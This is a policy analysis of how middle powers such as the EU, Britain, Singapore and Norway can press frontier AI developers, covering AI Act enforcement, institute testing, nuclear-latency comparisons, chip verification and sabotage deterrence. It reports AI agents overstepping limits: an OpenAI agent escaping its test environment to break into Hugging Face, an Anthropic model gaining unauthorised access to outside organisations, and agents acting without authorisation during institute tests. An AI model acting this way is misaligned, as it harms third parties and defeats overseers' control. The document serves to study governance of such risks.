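A middle power may want a say in how developers build and test their models, as well as access to them. Its demands could range from disclosure, which burdens a developer little, to limits on what the developer may build, which could cause it to lose its lead.

| Demand | Who has come closest | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of how developers assess risk | The EU, by law | Independent checks on what developers report |
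| Testing before release | The EU by law, Britain by agreement | An outside body that must approve a release |
| Reports of serious incidents | The EU, by law | A fixed deadline in the law, and clear coverage of accidents during testing |
| Limits on dangerous development | The EU, for companies that signed its code | Limits that someone other than the developer applies |
| Verified agreements between rival states | Nobody | A method of checking that both sides accept |

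### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

Most middle powers have written provisions on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, banning and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents, but few are binding. Schwab and colleagues coded 382 such provisions that twenty jurisdictions had adopted or proposed by 30 July 2026. Only 22% are in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for more than half of those, and ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own.

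Companies that build models face the fewest obligations. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, six are binding, and only two make a developer test its own model. One is in the EU's AI Act and the other in South Korea's AI law, although the paper's abstract counts only the EU's. South Korea's law covers fewer models. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. South Korea sets the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> and adds two further conditions. Outside the EU, no developer is legally required to report a serious incident.

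Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 forbid a use of AI and 24 forbid a capability. A regulator can test for a capability before release, but it can punish misuse only after it happens. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's can act on its findings.

These figures describe written rules, not how companies behave. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so Japan may be stricter in practice than its lack of binding law suggests. The paper's categories also come partly from EU law, which helps the EU score well.

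### What the EU requires of developers

The EU's duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also address dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. They must attack their own models to find weaknesses, and must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules.

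A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply, while others must show this another way. Signatories promise not to go ahead with a model whose systemic risks are unacceptable. No middle power has obtained anything closer to a limit on dangerous development, but the developer decides which risks are acceptable.

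By August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta refused, and the first list of signatories included no leading Chinese developer. Schwab and colleagues note that a 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to make a code apply to everyone, so the code's detailed safety commitments bind only the companies that accept them.

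The AI Office has considerable powers on paper. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to models, order companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, adds that the office can order a company to withdraw a model. A further regulation has been in force since 10 August. According to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it covers how providers must open their models to evaluators and how the Commission chooses independent experts.

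A fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about eleven days of revenue. A developer that expected to gain more than that by skipping a safety measure might prefer to pay the fine, unless it believed the Commission would also take its model off the European market.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them.

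By then the EU had a serious case to deal with. In July an OpenAI agent had escaped from its testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. That summer an Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

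In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The office asked, among other things, whether the companies ran their models in environments the models could not break out of. The Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss of control. In November, the Commission asked the companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what had changed since, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

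Through these requests, the EU has obtained disclosures that no other middle power could have compelled. But it may not have been able to prevent the accidents. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, and lawyers dispute whether the exemption covers an agent that escapes from a test and attacks someone else. If it does, the EU's most demanding rules did not yet apply at the stage when these accidents happened.

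The AI Office is also short of staff. According to an Agence Europe headline, 40 of its 140 staff members work on safety, and they have to oversee every leading developer in the world. According to an open letter summarised by Uuk, the most demanding duties rely on what developers declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

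American pressure adds to these difficulties. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that he has also dismissed the existential risk from AI as a "hoax". It also summarises a *New York Times* investigation, which found that the Commission's leaders had not decided whether to toughen their rules, because acting alone could cause economic and geopolitical harm.

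The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, until December 2027 at the earliest. American pressure was only part of the reason, since many Europeans also feared for their competitiveness. The rules for the most powerful models, which apply mainly to American companies, took effect on time.

### Whether EU rules change models elsewhere

The EU would have much more influence if its rules changed the models everyone uses. Many companies applied the EU's 2018 data protection law worldwide because, once they had rebuilt their systems to comply, it was not worth running a second version with weaker protections.

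Schwab and colleagues cite opposing views on whether AI will follow the same course. Christoph argues that it mostly will not, because a company can sell one model everywhere and give the full documentation only to European customers. Iradukunda argues that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so making a different version for each market would cost too much.

Each argument fits a different part of the rules. A company can easily keep paperwork within Europe, but if it tests a model thoroughly and fixes the problems it finds, users in Brazil benefit too. Neither argument shows that the EU made a company do something it would not have done anyway. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published their own safety frameworks before the code existed, and the code drew on such practices. A company can also keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with new Llama models that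 could process images, blaming unpredictable regulation.

There is no well-documented case yet of the AI Act making a leading developer change a model worldwide. The US government brought about such a change in less than three weeks in June 2026, when Anthropic trained a new classifier to get the American order lifted.

### The UK institute's influence without legal power

The best evidence that a middle power has changed developers' conduct comes from Britain. Its AI Security Institute has no statutory mandate, cannot give companies orders, and tests the models they choose to submit.

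The British government set up the institute's predecessor in 2023 with £100 million and recruited researchers from universities and leading developers. That year Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give Britain early or priority access to their models. The companies stood to gain skilled testing at no charge, the government's inside knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, and an outside opinion they could cite. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart published the results of joint tests they had run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the models were released.

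In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Some led to engineering fixes and others to further training of the classifiers that block dangerous requests. Anthropic wrote that one of the institute's attacks had led it to restructure its safeguards. Because both companies sell the same products in many countries, these changes protected people far beyond Britain. However, the companies chose what to publish, and neither described delaying or abandoning a model.

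The institute also finds out things that governments would otherwise have to take on trust. In July 2026 it reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during its tests. According to Schwab and colleagues, the institute recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. The events are valuable evidence about how agents behave, and they show that government testers can cause accidents too.

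If developers withdrew their cooperation, the institute could still test public models, as any customer can. It would lose access to models in the weeks before release, when flaws are easiest to fix, and to the versions without safeguards that testers use to find out what a model is capable of. Its staff would gradually fall behind. The institute therefore has a reason not to offend the companies it tests, although there is no public evidence that it has softened a finding.

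Competition from Washington may be a greater danger. Developers can now submit their models to American agencies for review before release, and a developer in a hurry may decide that one government's review is enough. Britain could make access compulsory by law, but companies might then release their models there late or not at all.

Other countries still want to work with Britain. In November, Norway agreed to cooperate with it on AI security and international governance, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

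### Leicht's objection to regulating from outside

Leicht doubts that middle powers' own laws can constrain the leading AI developers. In Schwab and colleagues' summary of the argument, the EU has repeatedly delayed its AI Act and would find it politically hard to enforce against American companies. International agreements cannot bind a US government that regards control over AI development as a strategic necessity. Earlier European technology rules reached American companies when the subject attracted little political attention, which is no longer the case. Leicht concludes that middle powers should focus on how people and organisations use AI.

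Schwab and colleagues answer that most of these countries already do. Their rules mainly cover public purchasing, online platforms, banks and government departments. This is also practical, since a financial regulator can put pressure on a bank it already supervises without waiting for a new law.

Leicht is right that regulating a foreign developer is hard, and the Commission's hesitation supports this. But the accidents of summer 2026 are a strong reason not to leave development unregulated. The agents attacked outside organisations during tests, so rules for hospitals or banks that use AI would not have applied to the developers responsible. Such an accident can harm Europe even if no European has bought the model.

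### Singapore, South Korea and India as intermediaries

A middle power can also try to help the United States and China agree. In April 2025 Singapore brought together more than 100 researchers, who produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. The Astralis Foundation counts it as one way middle powers have already made AI safer, because it gave researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere a shared agenda. The document covers how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and control systems once they are in use. The researchers looked for work that rivals can share without giving away an advantage, such as better ways to measure danger.

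Singapore did not need a frontier developer or a threat to achieve this. It had good relations with both sides and a reputation for technical competence, much as Sweden did when it worked on monitoring nuclear tests. But the participants were researchers, who could not commit their governments or employers to anything.

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) offers a theory of why rivals might need intermediaries. Nobody can fully explain how a large model reaches its answers, even with complete access to it, and companies and governments conceal further information for commercial and security reasons. Outsiders therefore have to rely on procedures such as audits, certificates and disclosure rules. The United States and China cannot credibly verify each other's capabilities or promises, so a technically able country with ties to both could gain influence by running procedures that both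 trust.

Tran describes a different strategy in each of three countries:

- **South Korea** delays and hedges. It sells memory chips to China and depends on the United States for security, so it avoids committing itself fully to either. Tran credits this with winning American permission for Samsung and SK Hynix to keep supplying their Chinese factories.
- **Singapore** aligns selectively. It cooperates with different powers on different subjects and writes rules that fit several systems. Companies have used its 2019 framework for AI governance as a template.
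- **India** tries to change what the negotiations are about. When it chaired the G20 in 2023, it moved the discussion from precaution and security towards development and inclusion.

The theory is plausible, but the cases do not test its central claim, because no middle power in them verified an AI system or a promise for both the US and China. South Korea won permission to trade, not a safety rule, and the US has since cut that permission back. India's success could even work against safety if talk of development displaces precaution. Tran acknowledges that the three cases are selective and does not claim that the countries planned these strategies.

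An intermediary would also need something to measure. Schwab and colleagues cite research on special hardware and cryptography that could confirm how much computing power a training run used without exposing the model. A trusted country might one day operate such a system, but it would first have to persuade both powers to install it. Even then, the system would measure computing power, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

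### Calls for international limits

Several middle powers stepped up their demands after the accidents. On 21 September Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). At its launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries supported it (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). Stubb and Støre want an international body to monitor AI safety. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI.

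On 9 November, governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies met in Paris and pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings of serious incidents (Teige 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*). Company participation makes the pledge more useful than a statement by governments alone. But it is only a pledge, and the companies already do much of the testing.

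Other proposals would stop some development altogether. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree on verifiable prohibitions by the end of 2026. Negotiators would find few national laws to copy. None of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found takes effect at a stated level of AI capability. Only one relates to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covers the ability to carry out cyberattacks, though the campaign lists both as dangers.

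A country without a frontier developer can call for a halt to developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without giving up a project of its own, so the United States can easily dismiss the call. To have any effect, middle powers would have to withhold something the developers need or offer something that makes a halt safer for both the United States and China, such as trusted inspectors.

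### Forethought's two-stage plan

Forethought has proposed a plan that starts with access and ends with binding limits. The plan assumes that American companies will probably build superintelligence, and that the United States could then become so rich and powerful that its allies no longer matter to it.

In the first stage, middle powers bargain with the United States, which needs them to stay ahead of China. They support it with chips, diplomacy and military help, and in return demand the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. If Washington refuses, they must be willing to turn to China and sell it their chips and chip-making equipment. Later, they could demand "kill switches", a means of destroying American data centres if the United States broke its promise.

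In the second stage, allies who see the United States heading for total dominance would first demand a pause or slowdown. Forethought thinks Washington might refuse, since pausing is a major sacrifice if it believes the technology is under control, and a pause would only postpone the problem. The allies would therefore also demand that any superintelligence refuse to help the United States attack them or interfere with their sovereignty.

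On the optimistic view, the United States would give up little by doing this, because it could still become rich and secure. On the pessimistic view, which Forethought also sets out, the promise would bind the United States only if no future government could retrain the AI, switch it off or replace it, so the country would have to give the AI military and political power permanently. The promise would also be very hard to check, because an inspector would have to judge whether people and other AI systems together could ever overcome the AI that was keeping it. Forethought compares this to predicting the winner of a civil war.

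The first stage also has problems. Threatening to supply China would invite the kind of American retaliation that makes chokepoints hard to use, and Forethought admits that such a threat is far outside current political debate. An ally that carried it out would also replace its dependence on the United States with dependence on China. Demanding the power to destroy American data centres would probably end the alliance that the demand was meant to protect.

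More importantly, the plan protects middle powers only from domination, which is one part of safety. An AI that reliably refused to attack Britain could still escape human control or help a terrorist make a pathogen. Helping the United States win a race also gives American developers less reason to slow down. Forethought hopes stronger middle powers could press both sides to be more careful, but accepts that more competitors could make the race worse.

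Forethought's more modest suggestions are easier to defend. Middle powers could ask to see the documents that set out how AI systems in the American government should behave, and argue that military AI should obey international law. Forethought advises them to start now, because their bargaining power will shrink as the United States pulls ahead.

### Whether access uses up the leverage

That advice raises a difficulty for the plan, because a government may have to use its bargaining power to secure access when that power is greatest. Suppose Washington would make concessions worth at most 40 units to keep an ally's cooperation. Guaranteeing access is a concession of 30 units, and delaying a dangerous model is one of 25, so the ally can have either but not both. It can have access and prompt warnings of serious incidents, which are a concession of only 5 units. An ally that puts access first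 can therefore still obtain small safety concessions, but probably not the ones that would slow a developer down.

Some governments already seem to make this choice. *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (Ariga, 2026) describes a 2026 summit in Spain on responsible military AI, where only 35 of 85 countries signed the final declaration. Ariga thinks that some held back because they were unsure of their future relations with the United States or China. Allies that build their forces around American AI may also end up using systems that have not passed the safety checks they publicly support. A 2026 American military strategy aims to deploy new frontier models within 30 days of public release.

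But some leverage can be used repeatedly. The EU keeps its legal powers when it uses them, and Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos in the same year that the AI Office sent the company formal questions about its accidents. The British institute gains expertise with each test. It also needs access to do its safety work, so for the institute, gaining access and improving safety support each other.

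The EU would find it hard to impose its heaviest penalty, ordering a developer to withdraw a model. This would take the model away from European users, who complained loudly when Washington did the same in June. The more Europe depends on a model, the less its developer will believe that the Commission would ban it. Fines hurt the company without cutting off users, but they may be too small to stop a company that is racing for the lead.

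Middle powers could pursue both access and safety by putting safety terms into the access agreement itself. Ariga proposes that members of Pax Silica adopt common standards for testing, audits and incident reports, and make them a condition for selling to member governments or sharing their computing power. The proposal's weakness is that Washington leads Pax Silica and is in a hurry to deploy AI. The November declaration from Paris, reproduced in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), also combines the two aims, calling for AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all".

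Britain has tried this on a small scale. Its July 2025 agreement with OpenAI covered possible investment in data centres, the use of AI in public services, and more sharing of technical information with the AI Security Institute. The agreement is not legally binding, but Britain used OpenAI's interest in British business to ask for safety cooperation.

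## Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it fails

Ward-Jackson and McBride took the idea of AI latency from nuclear strategy, so a government that follows their advice needs to know which parts of the nuclear experience carry over to AI.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the patron wants | Washington usually wanted its allies not to build a bomb | Washington welcomes weaker allied models and would probably oppose a frontier one | Mostly no |
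| Milestone | Enough fissile material for one weapon | No agreed threshold | No |
| Quality needed | A modest arsenal can deter | Some uses need a model near the frontier | Partly |
| Shelf life | Material keeps for decades | Chips and skills date within a year or two | No |
| Checking restraint | Inspectors account for the material | No comparable system | No |
| Ownership | Governments control the key material | Companies own the leading models | Partly |
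| Risk of attack | Iraq, Syria and Iran all suffered attacks | Rivals have little reason to attack a programme that trails | Partly |
| Dependence on a patron | Protection, fuel and technology | Models, chips and often protection | Yes |
| Need for assurance | Both sides must make believable promises | Both sides must, but about different things | Yes |

### Would Washington pay to prevent an allied model?

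Latency gave allies bargaining power because American officials feared an allied bomb. Few officials seem to fear an allied AI model in this way.

The US government publicly encourages allies to build models. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the White House science adviser urged countries to adopt the best available technology "while your national champions work to develop their own". The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a plan to include partner countries' leading AI companies in American export packages. These companies trail the frontier and buy American chips, so their success benefits American business. A government that threatened to build another model like South Korea's Motif 3 would therefore be threatening something Washington already recommends.

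In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Leicht said that a serious attempt to build a frontier model, however, would antagonise the United States. Washington could respond with tariffs, restrict intelligence sharing, or block sales of chips and coding agents.

Leicht expects Washington to dislike even a project that stayed four months behind the frontier and published its weights. Terrorists and hostile states would get each dangerous new ability four months after the United States did, and American companies would have only four months to sell a model before a free rival appeared.

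But Leicht also thinks that most people in Washington would not take such a project seriously at first, because so many attempts to catch up have failed, and that they "might just not care that much" about stopping the early chip shipments. That would help a coalition that wanted to build the model, but not one that hoped to give it up in exchange for concessions, because Washington will not make concessions to stop something it expects to fail.

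Even if American officials were afraid, they would pay no more than the harm they expect from the project or the cost of blocking it, whichever is smaller. The numbers below are invented.

| Case | Harm if it succeeds | Chance of success | Expected harm | Cost of blocking it | Most Washington would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally with a fuel plant and important American bases | 100 | 40% | 40 | 60 | 40 |
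| Ally with only a contract for a plant | 100 | 5% | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Allied frontier model | 100 | 10% | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| The same model, protected by chokepoints | 100 | 10% | 10 | 15 | 10 |

The top row resembles Japan's position, and the next row resembles South Korea's in 1975. An AI project is closer to South Korea's position because it needs American chips. The United States would lose little by refusing to sell them, since Nvidia already has more demand than it can meet. Leicht points out that Europe would go without chips if it were cut off, whereas supporters of chip sales to China often argue that a ban would push China to make its own. If the allies could retaliate by withholding chip-making machines or memory, blocking the project would hurt the United States more, and Washington might offer them more. But most of that bargaining power would come from control of the machines and memory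 rather than from the AI model.

The closest equivalent to a nuclear bargain may be an American offer that persuades a member to leave a coalition. According to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, the United States could see an independent set of AI technologies as a challenge to its national security and make bilateral deals to thwart it.

Forethought's plan relies on middle powers threatening to turn to China. It does not recommend that they build their own frontier models, because catching up looks too hard. On that view, Washington has more reason to fear losing an ally's chips and diplomatic support than to fear any model the ally might build.

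### What latency can still do

Ward-Jackson and McBride say that AI latency would bring both resilience and deterrence. Resilience does not depend on Washington's fears. Deterrence is possible too, but it works differently from nuclear deterrence.

Suppose a frontier model is worth 100 units a year to a country, and its best substitute is worth 70. Losing access to the frontier model would leave the country 30 units worse off, so it should concede at most 30 to a supplier that threatens to cut it off. Without the substitute, it might concede up to 100. The supplier therefore gains less from the threat, even if it does not fear the substitute. Any customer with another supplier has the same protection. That protection is weaker for cyber defence, where the substitute might be worth only 20 units and the supplier could still demand up to 80.

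This protects a country only against a supplier that wants something from it. In June 2026 Washington was not trying to extract anything from its allies. Leicht writes that the effects on them "weren't even seriously considered". A better substitute would have made the suspension less painful for foreign users but would not have prevented it.

### A moving target

Nuclear negotiators can ask an ally to stop at a known amount of fissile material, and inspectors can confirm that it has done so. AI has no equivalent stopping point. A promise to keep training runs below 10<sup>26</sup> operations would restrict a country less each year, because better methods get more out of the same computing power. Without a clear milestone, governments that only want insurance also cannot easily tell when a "good enough" model has stopped being good enough.

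Outsiders would also find an AI breakthrough harder to detect than a nuclear one. Iskander Rehman, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, notes that American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. Some senior Americans still doubted the evidence. Rehman expects no such signal when a developer first builds superintelligence, and thinks governments may recognise it only gradually. The difference is smaller than it looks, because experts also disagree about how close a latent nuclear state is to a usable weapon.

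A bomb can be useful without being the best in the world. In another interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani explain that deterrence depends on being able to strike back after an attack. Britain relies entirely on submarines for this. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that misses one submarine has probably gained nothing. Winter-Levy adds that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot force Russia to give way on the issues it cares about most.

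An AI model can be good enough for routine work but too weak for cyber defence. Leicht thinks a lead of a few months matters little in industrial research as long as a new product takes two years to reach the production line. The lead would matter more if automated factories shortened that wait, because a company could test each improvement sooner and use the results to make the next one.

A latent AI capability also loses value faster than a nuclear one. Japan can still use plutonium it separated years ago, but a compute reserve that can match a frontier training run in one month would, a year later, need about five months to match a new one. Nuclear skills also fade, as Sweden's did after 1968, but over decades. A finance ministry will be tempted to stop paying for new chips and training runs in any year when access seems safe.

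### Restraint that nobody can check

Inspections made Japan's promise not to build nuclear weapons more believable, so Japan could use the promise in bargaining. A country that promised not to build a frontier model would have no comparable way to prove it was keeping its word.

Researchers have designed parts of such a system. Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe AI chips with a built-in processor that could prove how someone had used them or prevent certain uses. Governments would have to agree on the design, oversee production, keep a register of chips and data centres, and create an international body to run the scheme. Two rival blocs that did not trust each other could each make one processor for every device, and the device would lock if its two processors disagreed.

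Inspectors would take a random sample of finished devices and examine each one closely. If they test one in every 1,000, and a cheat has tampered with *n* devices, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>

If inspectors test one device in every thousand at random, they have about a 63% chance of finding at least one compromised device when there are 1,000 of them, and 95% when there are 3,000. Secretly training a large model would take many compromised chips, so sampling could work well against it. But Aarne and Petrie note that someone who only wanted to steal a finished model might need to compromise just one device, which this test would catch one time in a thousand. They therefore add other defences, such as tamper-evident packaging and guards from rival countries at the factories. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task in this respect, because a thief cannot copy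 plutonium.

The other obstacle is that hardly anyone is asking middle powers for restraint. This could change. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose an agreement led by the United States and China to limit the scale of AI training and stop dangerous research until it is safe to continue. If the two governments were holding back their own companies, they would care much more about what Europe or Japan was building. A middle power's promise to stay out would then have bargaining value, as Japan's did when the United States wanted it to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

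### The role of companies

Governments ran most early nuclear weapons programmes, and Rehman notes that they kept their scientists isolated. Private companies now do most frontier AI work. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, describes a contest between governments and AI companies over who sets the rules for access, use and control.

A middle power therefore has to satisfy both a foreign government and a company. Leicht describes how, in December 2025, American negotiators brought food safety standards into talks on a technology agreement with Britain. OpenAI later retreated from a British data-centre project, citing copyright rules and energy prices. Leicht prefers deals with companies because governments tend to tie agreements to unrelated disputes, but companies can also change their minds, as OpenAI did.

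Private ownership of AI companies also weakens the commitments a middle power can offer. France cannot promise what Mistral will build as firmly as it can promise what its armed forces will do. The contrast with nuclear energy is only partial, because private companies own most of Japan's nuclear plants, but those companies work with material that governments license and inspectors account for.

### Could a lagging programme provoke sabotage?

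Latent nuclear states have sometimes been attacked before they could build a weapon. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that AI programmes face a similar danger: if one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and the expectation of sabotage could deter the attempt. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could destroy the other. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) says the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme is a closer parallel than mutual assured destruction, because the attack comes before the dangerous capability exists.

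The theory is mainly about the United States and China. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks it into steps and estimates a probability for each:

- China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless: 70%.
- If so, China delays the American work by at least six months through cyberattacks, physical sabotage or worse: 60%.
- If that happens, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war: 60%.

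Multiplying all three gives about 25% for the whole theory. The first two alone give a 42% chance of serious sabotage.

The first step barely applies to a middle power whose programme trails both superpowers. Delaney stresses that a rival is threatened by the gap in capabilities, and here the gap favours the superpowers. If China saw only a 5% chance that a European programme would leave it powerless, the same calculation would put the chance of serious sabotage at 3%.

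A joint project that looked likely to reach the frontier would carry more risk than this, because it would be a more attractive target. A country that neglected safety to catch up could also frighten its allies, since a developer that lost control of its AI would endanger everyone. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this reaction to a state that let AI systems design their successors with little human oversight. An agreement to halt the development of superintelligence would raise the risk further. MIRI argues that a coalition that controlled advanced chips and cloud computing could detect and deter projects in countries that refused to join.

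A middle power may also be safer to attack than the United States. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that American policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A saboteur might doubt that Washington would risk nuclear escalation over a data centre in Canada or South Korea. For Europe, Russia may be a more likely attacker than China. Delaney thinks Russia has more reason to sabotage others because it cannot compete in AI, and Rehman notes that it has already carried out industrial sabotage across Europe. Russia would not need to believe that Europe was close to superintelligence before attacking.

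Critics doubt that threats of sabotage would keep the peace even between the superpowers. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that the red lines are unclear and hard to monitor, and that sabotage might not stop a determined developer. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that rivals cannot see each other's progress well enough. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without precise red lines. They say that nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though the United States has never specified exactly what would trigger retaliation.

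The critics are probably right that poor information makes sabotage an unreliable source of stability. It also means that a rival might mistake a lagging state's modest programme for a dangerous one. Publishing models and test results would reduce that risk, much as openly declared nuclear plants drew more offers of American cooperation than hidden ones. The United States would rarely need to sabotage an ally's project, because it could refuse to sell the ally chips.

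Two studies from the research organisation RAND suggest relying less on threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI industry more resilient, and Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds mutual restraint and assurance. A middle power can protect its substitute model at little cost by keeping copies in several places, but destroyed chips would be much harder to replace.

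### What researchers have used the analogy for

The nuclear comparison in AI policy is older than the debate about middle powers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history in four areas: the early control of new technologies, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Bargaining between a patron and its non-nuclear allies is not one of the four areas.

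Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ. It provides concepts such as deterrence, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss because governments once seriously considered handing atomic energy to an international body. It also provides warnings, such as the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology that the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. One study in the review concludes that rivals will not accept AI rules that lock in one country's lead.

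Many of the works consider an AI version of the IAEA, but most also stress its limits. Software is harder to track than uranium, companies play a larger part, and governments do not agree about the danger. Several authors therefore suggest controlling chips, which are physical objects that few companies can make. Chips are still an imperfect parallel to uranium, because they give off no radiation and anyone can copy a model once its weights are public.

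Hatz also reports the objection that nuclear history happened only once, so nobody can tell which of its features produced the outcome. The history of hedging is slightly better evidence, since several countries tried it and got different results. But most of them were bargaining with the same patron, the United States, during the Cold War, so their experience may be better evidence of what it feared then than of how latency works in general.

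### Dependence and assurance

The best reason to keep the comparison is that nuclear allies and AI middle powers depend on a patron in similar ways. South Korea's pursuit of a bomb put American protection at risk years before a bomb could have replaced it. A coalition that started a frontier model would face the same risk, because it would rely on American chips and coding agents until its own model was ready. The nuclear record is a good guide here because the problem comes from relying on one supplier for both protection and the means of replacing it.

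Assurance also matters in both cases, but an AI middle power has to promise to keep American models from leaking. Washington has little interest in a promise not to build a model, because it expects that model to fail. Leicht's interviewer cited a *Wired* report that the June order was partly a reaction to Anthropic giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that American officials accused of having ties to China. Leicht expects that allied companies will have to meet American standards on cybersecurity and links to China before they get the most restricted models. An ally could let inspectors check that its companies meet those standards, which would make its promise believable, as safeguards did for Japan.

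The supplier also has to make a believable promise. Leicht recommends equal treatment, which anyone could check for ordinary commercial models by comparing what customers in the United States and the partner country can buy. Equal treatment would not have protected foreign users of Fable 5 in June, because Americans lost the model as well. It would help against a policy of giving foreigners weaker versions or later access, if the promise covered quality and release dates.

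Japan earned trust by accepting inspections before it expanded its fuel programme. A middle power could likewise secure its data centres and vet the companies that would use restricted models before it asks Washington for access. Washington would then have less reason to refuse, and these measures would also protect any model the country built itself.
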